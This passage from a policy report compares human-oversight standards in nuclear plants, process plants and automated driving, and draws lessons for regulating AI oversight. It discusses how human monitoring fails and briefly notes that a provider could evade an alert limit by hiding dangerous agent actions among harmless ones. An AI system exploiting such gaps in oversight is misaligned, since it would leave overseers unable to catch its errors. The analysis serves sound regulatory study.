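The plant must also show that operators will have working instruments, a usable route, tools, radios, written procedures and training. It needs enough people for the task without counting the fire brigade, who will be fighting the fire. If smoke could significantly affect visibility, the plant should generally get no credit for the action.

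A randomly selected crew then carries out the action while someone times it. The plant may not lay out the tools beforehand or pick the crew that trained most recently. A valve wheel that tends to be stiff should also be stiff in the demonstration.

Even a good demonstration leaves out some conditions that an operator may face in a real fire, such as water on the floor, a locked door or a frightened colleague. An operator wearing breathing apparatus may also struggle to see and talk. The time available must therefore exceed the demonstrated time by a margin.

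### Thirty minutes available

Suppose a fire will disable a plant's cooling 30 minutes after the first alarm unless workers close a valve in one room and open a circuit breaker in another. The control room needs 8 minutes to diagnose the problem. Two workers, one for each room, then need 5 minutes to reach the equipment and 6 minutes to operate it. They finish 19 minutes after the alarm, which leaves a margin of 11 minutes.

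| Situation | Diagnosis | Travel | Action | Total | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full crew, one alarm | 8 min | 5 min | 6 min | 19 min | 11 min |
| Second alarm | 19 min | 5 min | 6 min | 30 min | 0 |
| One worker instead of two | 8 min | 10 min | 12 min | 30 min | 0 |
| Second alarm and one worker | 19 min | 10 min | 12 min | 41 min | 11 min too late |

In the second row, an unrelated alarm interrupts the diagnosis. The crew spends 9 minutes on it and another 2 working out where they had left off. In the third row, a single worker closes the valve, walks 5 minutes to the other room and then opens the breaker. Either change uses up the whole margin, even though nobody has made a mistake or worked more slowly.

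Whether 11 minutes was enough to begin with is a matter of judgement. In 2004 the NRC convened six experts to suggest a margin, because it had found no suitable data. They went through examples step by step and estimated the delays that a demonstration would miss. For an action that took 24 minutes in a demonstration, their estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. They agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. By that measure, an action demonstrated in 19 minutes needs 38 minutes available, so the plant in the example would fail even with a full crew and one alarm.

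The NRC does not treat the factor of two as a fixed rule, and a figure that six people agreed on is weak evidence. But the six did at least consider particular causes of delay, and nobody seems to have done that for the four seconds that aircraft manufacturers allowed pilots. The NRC also accepts that if operators have only a few tens of minutes for a complicated action, a plant may be unable to show by this method that the action is reliable. The plant would then have to install physical protection.

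### Minimum times for designers

The fire guide starts from a time that a crew has demonstrated. A US industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, instead sets minimum times that designers must allow before they can count on an operator. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, set out the figures in the 1994 edition, which draw on measurements of crews in simulators:

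| Type of event | Time to diagnose | Time to act | Minimum for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately frequent | 5 min | 1 min, plus 1 per manipulation | 7 min |
| Infrequent | 10 min | 3 min, plus 1 per manipulation | 14 min |
| Very rare and severe | 20 min | 5 min, plus 1 per manipulation | 26 min |

The criteria allow operators more time for rarer events, presumably because operators have less practice in recognising them. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) explains that the criteria determine whether an operator may perform an action. If the operator may not, the designer must automate the action or redesign the system.

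This is a design standard that takes account of human limits. Its minimum times apply to the plant's design, so an operator who needs nine minutes to diagnose a common fault doesn't breach it. According to an earlier edition's text on GlobalSpec, the times are not meant for setting response times in procedures or training. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants validate and track the times they rely on.

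Korean safety analyses are stricter, and for many accidents assume that operators do nothing for 30 minutes. For a break in one pipe, the NRC accepted an assumption of 10 minutes at the American plant on which the Korean design was modelled. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean engineering company, consider 30 minutes too conservative. Assuming a longer delay makes the calculated accident worse and leaves less margin below the safety limits. A provider of AI tools would raise the same complaint if a law assumed that human overseers react slowly.

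### Testing whole crews

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), known as NUREG-0711, calls for companies to carry out an *integrated system validation*, because timing one action does not show whether a crew can run the whole plant. In the validation, crews handle normal operations and accidents in a realistic simulator. This tests the equipment, software, procedures and people together, which makes it a working example of a joint performance standard.

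Before the test, the company lists its *important human actions*. These include every action that its accident analysis relies on, those that matter most in its risk calculations, and those that people would have to take in place of digital controls disabled by a shared fault. The company must then use the simulator to check its assumptions about how people perform these actions.

The test team must not have worked on the design. The participants should be licensed operators rather than engineers or trainers, and should vary in age, skill and experience. The company must not choose crews because they are good, or reuse people from earlier tests. It trains the participants until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios. It also has to test the smallest crew the plant may have on duty, which would expose the problem of the single worker in the fire example.

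Observers record whether the plant stays within its limits, how long tasks take, which steps operators omit and which wrong actions they take. They also measure workload and how well operators understand the state of the plant. The company decides beforehand which measures determine a pass, and must resolve any failure on those measures before the NRC accepts the design. The company should allow a margin of error, because performance may vary more in a real plant than in the test.

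NUREG-0711 does not prescribe a number of crews for the validation. Like small tests of pilots, the validation can reveal a confusing design but cannot prove a very low failure rate. Crews in a simulator also feel no pressure to keep producing electricity, which the NRC lists as a possible limitation of the results.

### Reactors that count on nobody

The NRC's Part 53, an optional set of rules for licensing new reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Under its *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (eCFR), a plant is *interaction-dependent* if it needs people to limit the harm from some accidents and *self-reliant* if it does not.

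eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets the criteria for a self-reliant plant. The plant must meet its safety limits without relying on any human action. Its protection must also withstand credible human errors, including failures to act, and must not depend on a person taking over when equipment breaks. A reactor that cools itself by natural circulation might qualify, but not if a worker could disable the cooling by closing the wrong valve.

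These plants still have operators, although the safety case doesn't depend on them. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires licensed operators to monitor the reactor continuously and be able to shut it down immediately from where they are. They need a less demanding form of licence, however. Perkins Coie's *NRC finalizes new risk informed technology inclusive regulatory framework* describes a new class of "generally licensed" operators, who replace the individually licensed ones.

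A company with an interaction-dependent plant must use human factors analyses to justify the number and qualifications of its operators. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) points out that under the older rules, small plants would have needed exemptions for unusual staffing. The NRC now scales its own reviews too, and its staff can concentrate on the human actions that matter most for safety. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) explains that NUREG-0711 was written for large water-cooled reactors and may demand more than the lower risk of some new designs justifies.

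The two classes let companies choose between making people unnecessary for safety and proving that people can do what safety requires. But a reactor can do without its operators only in the accidents that its designers analysed. In an accident they overlooked, the plant may need its operators, who will have had little reason to practise.

### The factor of ten in process plants

Refineries and chemical works add up their protection with a simpler sum. Suppose the device that controls the level in a petrol tank fails once in ten years. An alarm then sounds, and an operator has to stop the flow before the tank overflows. If the operator fails one time in ten, the tank overflows once in 100 years:

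0.1 failures per year × 0.1 = 0.01 overflows per year

If the company's target is one overflow in 1,000 years, it needs a further tenfold reduction. It could install a separate sensor that closes the valve automatically and fails no more than one time in ten.

The company could also reach the target on paper by claiming that its operator fails only once in 100 times. The usual practice under IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, prevents this. Alarms normally reach the operator through the plant's ordinary control system, and the standard limits the risk reduction a company may claim from that system to a factor of ten. Analysts apply the same limit to the alarm and the operator's response together. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, accepts somewhat larger claims if the alarm meets the requirements for safety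 equipment, but it advises against ever assuming that an operator fails less often than once in 100 times.

A company can claim at most a factor of ten, and only if the operator has a clear alarm, a written response, training and enough time. If the operator in the example fails one time in three, the tank overflows about once in 30 years, or once in 300 with the automatic valve, and the company misses its target. Adding a second alarm for the same operator doesn't make up the difference, because someone who is away from the desk will miss both.

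The alarm must also be independent of the fault, because even a reliable operator can't respond to an alarm that the fault has disabled. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck during filling. The operators' high-level alarms relied on that gauge, so they didn't sound, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

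### How many alarms a person can handle

Operators can also fail because they get too many alarms. In 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

EEMUA's guide to alarm systems, Publication 191, gives benchmarks for the load on one operator:

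| Situation | Alarms | EEMUA's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Fewer than one in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| | One in 5 minutes | Manageable |
| | One in 2 minutes | Probably too demanding |
| | More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |

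Averages can be misleading, since a plant that averages one alarm every ten minutes over a month may still have had 200 in its worst ten minutes. Good practice also restricts alarms to events that require the operator to act, so a message that a pump has started normally belongs in a log.

### What AI rules could borrow

A ceiling on claimed human reliability would be the easiest of these ideas to adopt. A provider that assumes radiologists will catch 90% of its tool's misses would already be at the ceiling, and even that assumption would be generous without evidence. The testers in Anthropic's experiment reduced the risk from dangerous commands by a factor of only 1.16, and even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment reduced the risk from wrong suggestions by a factor of less than two.

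A ceiling on credit for human oversight is unfair to excellent overseers, and it may force providers to pay for protection they don't need. A law could soften the ceiling by giving no credit for untested oversight and crediting tested oversight at the rate the test supports, up to a factor of ten. It could allow more credit only after a much larger test with seeded errors.

Time margins would suit AI agents. Suppose reviewers in a trial need 20 seconds to check a bank transfer. Under the NRC panel's factor of two, the agent would have to hold each transfer for at least 40 seconds. If the same reviewer supervises two agents and both send a transfer at once, the second transfer waits 20 seconds and takes another 20 to check, which leaves no margin. The provider would therefore have to state how many agents one person can supervise, and the deployer would have to keep to that number.

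Alert limits would help the same reviewer. A limit of one request every ten minutes would allow 48 in an eight-hour day, fewer than some of Anthropic's testers received in a single session. Most of Claude Code's permission requests concern harmless commands, so by control-room standards they shouldn't be alarms. But a provider could meet the limit by hiding dangerous actions along with harmless ones, so a regulator should combine it with a test of how many dangerous actions go through without an alert.

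### Where the comparison breaks down

A plant alarm has a defined trigger and a defined response, such as closing the inlet valve when the tank is 90% full. Engineers work out both in advance by asking how each part might fail. Nobody can do this for every error that a general-purpose AI system might make. If a chatbot invents a clause in a contract, no alarm alerts the lawyer reading the draft, and she has no written procedure to follow. Her response time cannot start until she notices the problem herself.

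The calculation for the petrol tank also needs a failure rate. Companies have decades of records on valves and level sensors, but an AI system's error rate can change with each update and depends on what users ask it to do. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a year, and nobody knows whether it gets one in 100 wrong or one in 10,000. Even if the firm knows that its overseer catches exactly nine errors in ten, it could expect anything from ten wrong payments a year to one every ten years.

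Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the operator's failures are unrelated to the machine's. An AI system that gives a wrong answer with a convincing explanation breaks this assumption, because the output that contains the error also makes the overseer more likely to accept it. The stuck gauge at Buncefield similarly caused the overflow and kept the alarms from sounding.

These problems are smaller for narrow tools, whose errors a hospital can count, and for a few precisely defined tasks in overseeing a general-purpose agent, such as stopping a payment run. But a provider cannot work out a failure rate for staff who are told to notice anything that goes wrong. A deployer may have good reasons to give its staff that instruction, just as reactors designed to be safe without operator action still have operators, but it should not claim any risk reduction from the instruction in its safety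 case.

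## Automated driving: monitoring, takeover and blame

A nuclear plant can select and train its operators, but the person who oversees an automated car is usually its owner, who has an ordinary driving licence and may have only glanced at the manual. Regulators have already had to decide what to require of this person, and they allow two arrangements.

The standards body SAE International has drawn up a scale of driving automation. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in whenever the system gets something wrong. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. At Level 3, the driver may look away, for example to watch a film, but must take over when the car signals them to.

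A Level 2 driver must watch for rare failures, a task people do badly in vigilance experiments. A Level 3 driver doesn't have to notice them, but must quickly resume a task she had stopped following.

### How a car checks that its driver is watching

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the international rules for the first arrangement. The EU applies it, but the US does not. The regulation assumes that the better a system is, the more its driver will trust it and the less she will supervise it, so it requires the car to monitor whether her hands are on the wheel and where she is looking.

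The table shows the latest time for each step if a driver looks away and ignores every warning.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 469 m |
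| 18 seconds | Start bringing itself to a safe stop | 650 m |

A driver who takes her hands off the wheel gets a warning after five seconds, or ten if she is watching the road. An April 2026 proposal (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) would let cars omit this warning on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. If a driver's inattention triggers more than one emergency stop, the system must stay off until she restarts the car.

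The regulation allows five seconds before the first warning, but manufacturers may warn sooner and have good reason to. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The drivers in that study were steering and braking for themselves. A Level 2 car will handle most of what happens in those five seconds, but the driver is there for the cases it can't handle.

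The regulation is also weak on short glances back at the road. The manufacturer decides how long a driver must look at the road before she counts as attentive again, and the minimum is 0.2 seconds. If a car always used that minimum, a driver could repeatedly look at her phone for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96% of the journey looking at her phone. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated glances but doesn't say how many are too many.

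All these requirements apply to the car. The drafters state that the regulation sets none for drivers, though it leaves them responsible for controlling the vehicle. The first arrangement therefore combines a design standard (the car must check the driver's hands and eyes) with a human performance standard (the driver must catch the car's errors). The drafters concede that monitoring systems cannot directly detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

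### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. An obstacle then appeared in the car's path, and the car did not react. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. A monitoring system of the kind Regulation 171 requires would have rated these drivers as attentive.

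Drivers also look away more on real roads when automation is on. Morando and colleagues (2021) studied 290 occasions on which Tesla owners switched Autopilot off. With Autopilot on, 22% of the drivers' glances downwards or at the central screen lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% when they drove by hand. Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 people for four weeks. By the end, those whose car could steer itself were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Neither study measured crashes, and the second was very small, but its result suggests that a short approval test with new users will overestimate how attentive drivers are after weeks of use.

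### The Autopilot recall

The best road data come from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigated Tesla's Autopilot for more than two years. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, across every model equipped with Autopilot, to strengthen the system's controls through a software update.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. For 109 crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

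| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, then, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

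These drivers met every condition that the car imposed, including Tesla's checks on their engagement, but failed to do what the law required of them. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks with unusually permissive operation, and that its name encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

Autopilot's design also discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. In rival cars, a driver could adjust the steering by hand and the system would then resume steering. Autopilot resisted the adjustment and then stopped steering, though the cruise control could stay on. In 55 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automated steering this way without realising it, and 43 of these crashes happened within five seconds of the steering switching off.

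NHTSA's figures show how supervision of Autopilot can fail, but not whether Autopilot makes crashes more likely. Investigators looked only at crashes, and gaps in Tesla's data left the true crash rate uncertain.

In April 2024, after identifying 20 crashes that followed the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). One of the changes let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of a lever, but NHTSA told Tesla that this was not the default in cars already on the road. Drivers had to find the setting in a menu, and could switch it off again even while driving. An optional safety feature will probably help the least careful drivers less than others, even though they need it most.

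### When the monitoring works as designed

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera checks where they are looking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at over 70 mph, killing three people. In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the car's central screen. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired, speeding through a work zone and probably using a phone. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. In both cases, a driver ahead had just swerved around the stationary car.

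Ford's camera-based monitoring reset its distraction timer after a brief glance at the road, the weakness that Regulation 171 leaves manufacturers to solve. It also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one watching a phone held up in the same line of sight. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA. That may be true, but it is a weak defence, because the monitoring could work as Ford intended and still fail to detect a driver who wasn't watching the road.

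The US has no national performance requirements for driver monitoring, though the NTSB has called for them. In September 2026, a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works, after someone had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

### Europe votes on supervised self-driving

European regulators must decide this month whether to accept Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Level 2 system. It drives in cities as well as on motorways, and the driver may take her hands off the wheel. An official at the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, stresses in Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026) that the system is still driver assistance, despite its name.

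RDW approved the system for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. According to Electrek (2026), the approval combines Regulation 171 with exemptions under Article 39, an EU provision for new technology that the existing rules do not cover.

The Dutch safety case for Tesla's FSD Supervised depends on the driver. *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, concludes that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment, made over 1,000 test runs and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. It adds that nearly 40,000 Teslas have since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents".

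That figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary driving would lead to only about 0.1 deaths over 24 million kilometres. The distance also averages 600 kilometres per car, and over-reliance may take longer than that to develop.

The safety council ETSC asked in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) how RDW had assessed over-reliance after weeks or months of use, and how far hands-off driving slows drivers' reactions. RDW says it cannot always publish details, because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. A Reuters investigation, summarised in The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026), found the safety evidence thinner than Tesla claims.

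EU countries will vote on 15 December on whether to approve Tesla's assisted driving system. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) explains that approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population, and that a rejection would also invalidate the national approvals. France, which had objected to the system, now supports it. After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened its driver monitoring, reduced how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

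The regulators got these changes by pressing the manufacturer, and none of them requires drivers to be more vigilant. But there is still no public evidence of how often experienced users catch the system's errors. Deliberately introducing errors on a public road would be too dangerous, so a regulator could instead repeat the test-track experiment with owners who have used the system for several months. As in the test for radiologists, 29 successes in a row would show a success rate of at least 90% in that situation.

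### Ten seconds to take over

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers the second arrangement. It applies to automated lane keeping systems, which the Vehicle Certification Agency describes in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* as performing the driving task "instead of the driver on motorway-type roads". The first version limited them to 60 km/h. In June 2022, regulators adopted an amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

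The driver may stop watching the road, but the car must check that she is in her seat, belted and available. It must detect at least two signs that she is available within the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it does not detect them, it warns her, and after at most 15 seconds it requests a takeover.

The takeover itself has a fixed sequence:

1. The car issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over, when it reaches or approaches the limit of what it can handle. Any built-in screen that the driver is using for something else must switch off at once, as an earlier UNECE text explains.
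2. If she does not respond, the car must intensify the warning within four seconds.
3. If she still does not respond, the car starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It must wait at least ten seconds after the first request before doing this, unless it has a serious fault.

The car keeps driving during those ten seconds and, at 130 km/h, covers about 361 metres. If it then brakes at the normal maximum, it needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop, which brings the total distance to 524 metres. A car can plan that far ahead for the end of a motorway, but not for a tyre lying in the road. For sudden hazards, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself, whatever the driver is doing.

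Regulation 157 therefore resembles the American rules for self-reliant reactors more than Regulation 171 does. The driver has duties, but the car must be able to handle the situation if she fails to perform them. The fallback can still be dangerous, since a car that stops in a motorway lane at night creates the same hazard that the two Fords ran into. The 2022 amendment reduces this risk by letting suitably equipped cars change lanes before they stop.

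### How quickly, and how well, do people take over?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies, in which the average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower when they held a device, did something that required looking away, or had not yet experienced a takeover in the experiment. They were faster when the situation was urgent.

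An average takeover time of 2.7 seconds is well under ten, but some drivers are much slower. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people take over in a motorway simulator when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading. The slowest reader took 21 seconds, long enough to travel 758 metres at 130 km/h. Some of these drivers may have taken longer because they had no need to hurry, so the figures don't show how they would respond to an emergency.

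A driver who has taken back the wheel may not yet be in control. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after a takeover. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted faster but generally worse. A regulator who measured only takeover time would therefore have rated the worse takeovers more highly.

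Most of this evidence comes from simulators, with volunteers who expected something to happen. A driver who has watched a film for an hour may do worse, and few Level 3 cars are on the road to provide better data. Still, the studies support the general design of Regulation 157, which requires a fallback for when the driver doesn't respond in time. Most people can respond to a clear request within ten seconds, but some can't, and many who do will drive poorly for a while, so a rule that relied on every driver would be unsafe.

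A Level 3 driver gets a loud request to take over and about ten seconds to do so. A Level 2 driver may get no request at all, and in nearly half of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA could time, the driver had less than five seconds to see the hazard. The law still holds the Level 2 driver responsible for the result.

### What can a person fairly be asked to do?

In their joint report *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reasoned that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it. They concluded that the law should not call a car self-driving if it is safe only while someone watches it. If the car is safe without a watcher, they argued, it makes no sense to punish the person inside for failing to watch.

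Under the Commissions' proposal, that person stops being a driver and becomes a *user-in-charge* while the car drives itself. She must be fit and qualified to drive, so she cannot be drunk or asleep. She must also respond to a transition demand if it is clear, reaches more than one of her senses and gives her enough time to understand the situation. At Level 3 of the SAE scale, the user is also expected to react to an obvious mechanical failure without any request. The Commissions did not want safety to depend on that, since someone absorbed in a film may not realise what a strange vibration means.

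Parliament adopted most of this in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. The Act's safety principles set a standard for the car rather than the person in it, and must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

While an authorised feature is driving, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light or hits a cyclist, the regulator can fine the company that obtained the authorisation or withdraw the authorisation. The user remains responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates victims of crashes that an automated car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

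The immunity ends when the time allowed for a takeover runs out, whether or not the user has taken over. The Act therefore still contains a human performance standard, but one that most people can meet. A manufacturer could take advantage of this by programming its cars to request a takeover whenever they are slightly unsure, which would shift responsibility back to the user just before things go wrong. The authorisation rules on transition demands are meant to prevent this, and a regulator could check whether they do by comparing how often each model makes such requests and how often a crash follows.

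The protection has no practical effect until the government finishes the detailed rules. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The protection will not apply to people driving Level 2 cars, who still count as drivers, or to the safety operator of a test vehicle.

### Tempe: the operator goes to court

Rafaela Vasquez was the safety operator in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. But it also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent.

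Uber's choices had made Vasquez's attention critical. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. That software delayed braking for a second after detecting an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber relied on the operator to compensate for these limitations. It had a camera pointed at her, but managers seldom checked the recordings.

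In 2019 a prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The case is one of the clearest examples of a moral crumple zone, although Vasquez bore some blame. She was paid to watch the road, and an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death.

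The criminal case gave Uber no reason to design for inattentive operators, but other pressures did. Uber suspended its tests for nine months, then resumed them with two people in each car, whom it monitored in real time. A company whose crash attracted less publicity might not have changed anything.

### Benavides: the manufacturer pays a share

A Florida jury divided the blame for a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot from braking. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

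In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026).

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. This is a serious argument, since no design can prevent every form of recklessness, but drivers are very likely to reach for a dropped phone in a car that seems to be driving itself. In medical device terms, that is closer to use error than to abnormal use. Tesla has a better point in the fact that McGee was pressing the accelerator at the same time.

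Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the case went to appeal. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court in July to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. That limit would reduce Tesla's total bill from $243 million to about $170 million.

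### What blame does to design

An example shows how these outcomes affect a manufacturer. Suppose a better driver-monitoring system costs €100 per car and prevents one fatal crash for every 20,000 cars. If such a crash does €5 million of harm, the system prevents €250 of harm per car and is clearly worth installing.

| Who bears the loss | What the manufacturer saves per car | Does it pay to install the system? |
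|---|---|---|
| The driver or operator alone | €0 | No |
| The manufacturer, for 33% | €83 | No |
| The manufacturer, in full | €250 | Yes |

Compensation based on the jury's division of blame would fall €17 short of giving this manufacturer a financial reason to act, though the division may seem fair. Punitive damages raise Tesla's total bill in Benavides to nearly 1.9 times the victims' losses, and it would still be 1.3 times those losses under the proposed limit. But most victims never get a verdict. According to Insurance Journal, earlier lawsuits over Tesla's self-driving features had ended in settlements or dismissals without a trial. If only one crash in ten led to a payment of 1.9 times the loss, and the rest cost the manufacturer nothing, the system would save the manufacturer about €47 per car.

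Rare, very large verdicts are therefore an unreliable way to make manufacturers design for human limits. They also come late. More than six years passed between the Key Largo crash and the verdict, and by then Tesla had changed its driver monitoring several times. A recall takes effect sooner, and a condition of approval, such as those that EU countries have obtained from Tesla, takes effect before most of the cars are on the road.

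The British solution comes closest to making the manufacturer bear the full loss, but only once it applies for authorisation. A company that sells the same car as driver assistance avoids the regulatory duties and leaves the driver responsible for supervising it. As such a system improves, its driver will watch less, and the company will have more reason to keep calling her the driver. The Act limits this by making it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself without monitoring. But a driver who has travelled 10,000 kilometres without having to intervene may come to think so without any advertising.
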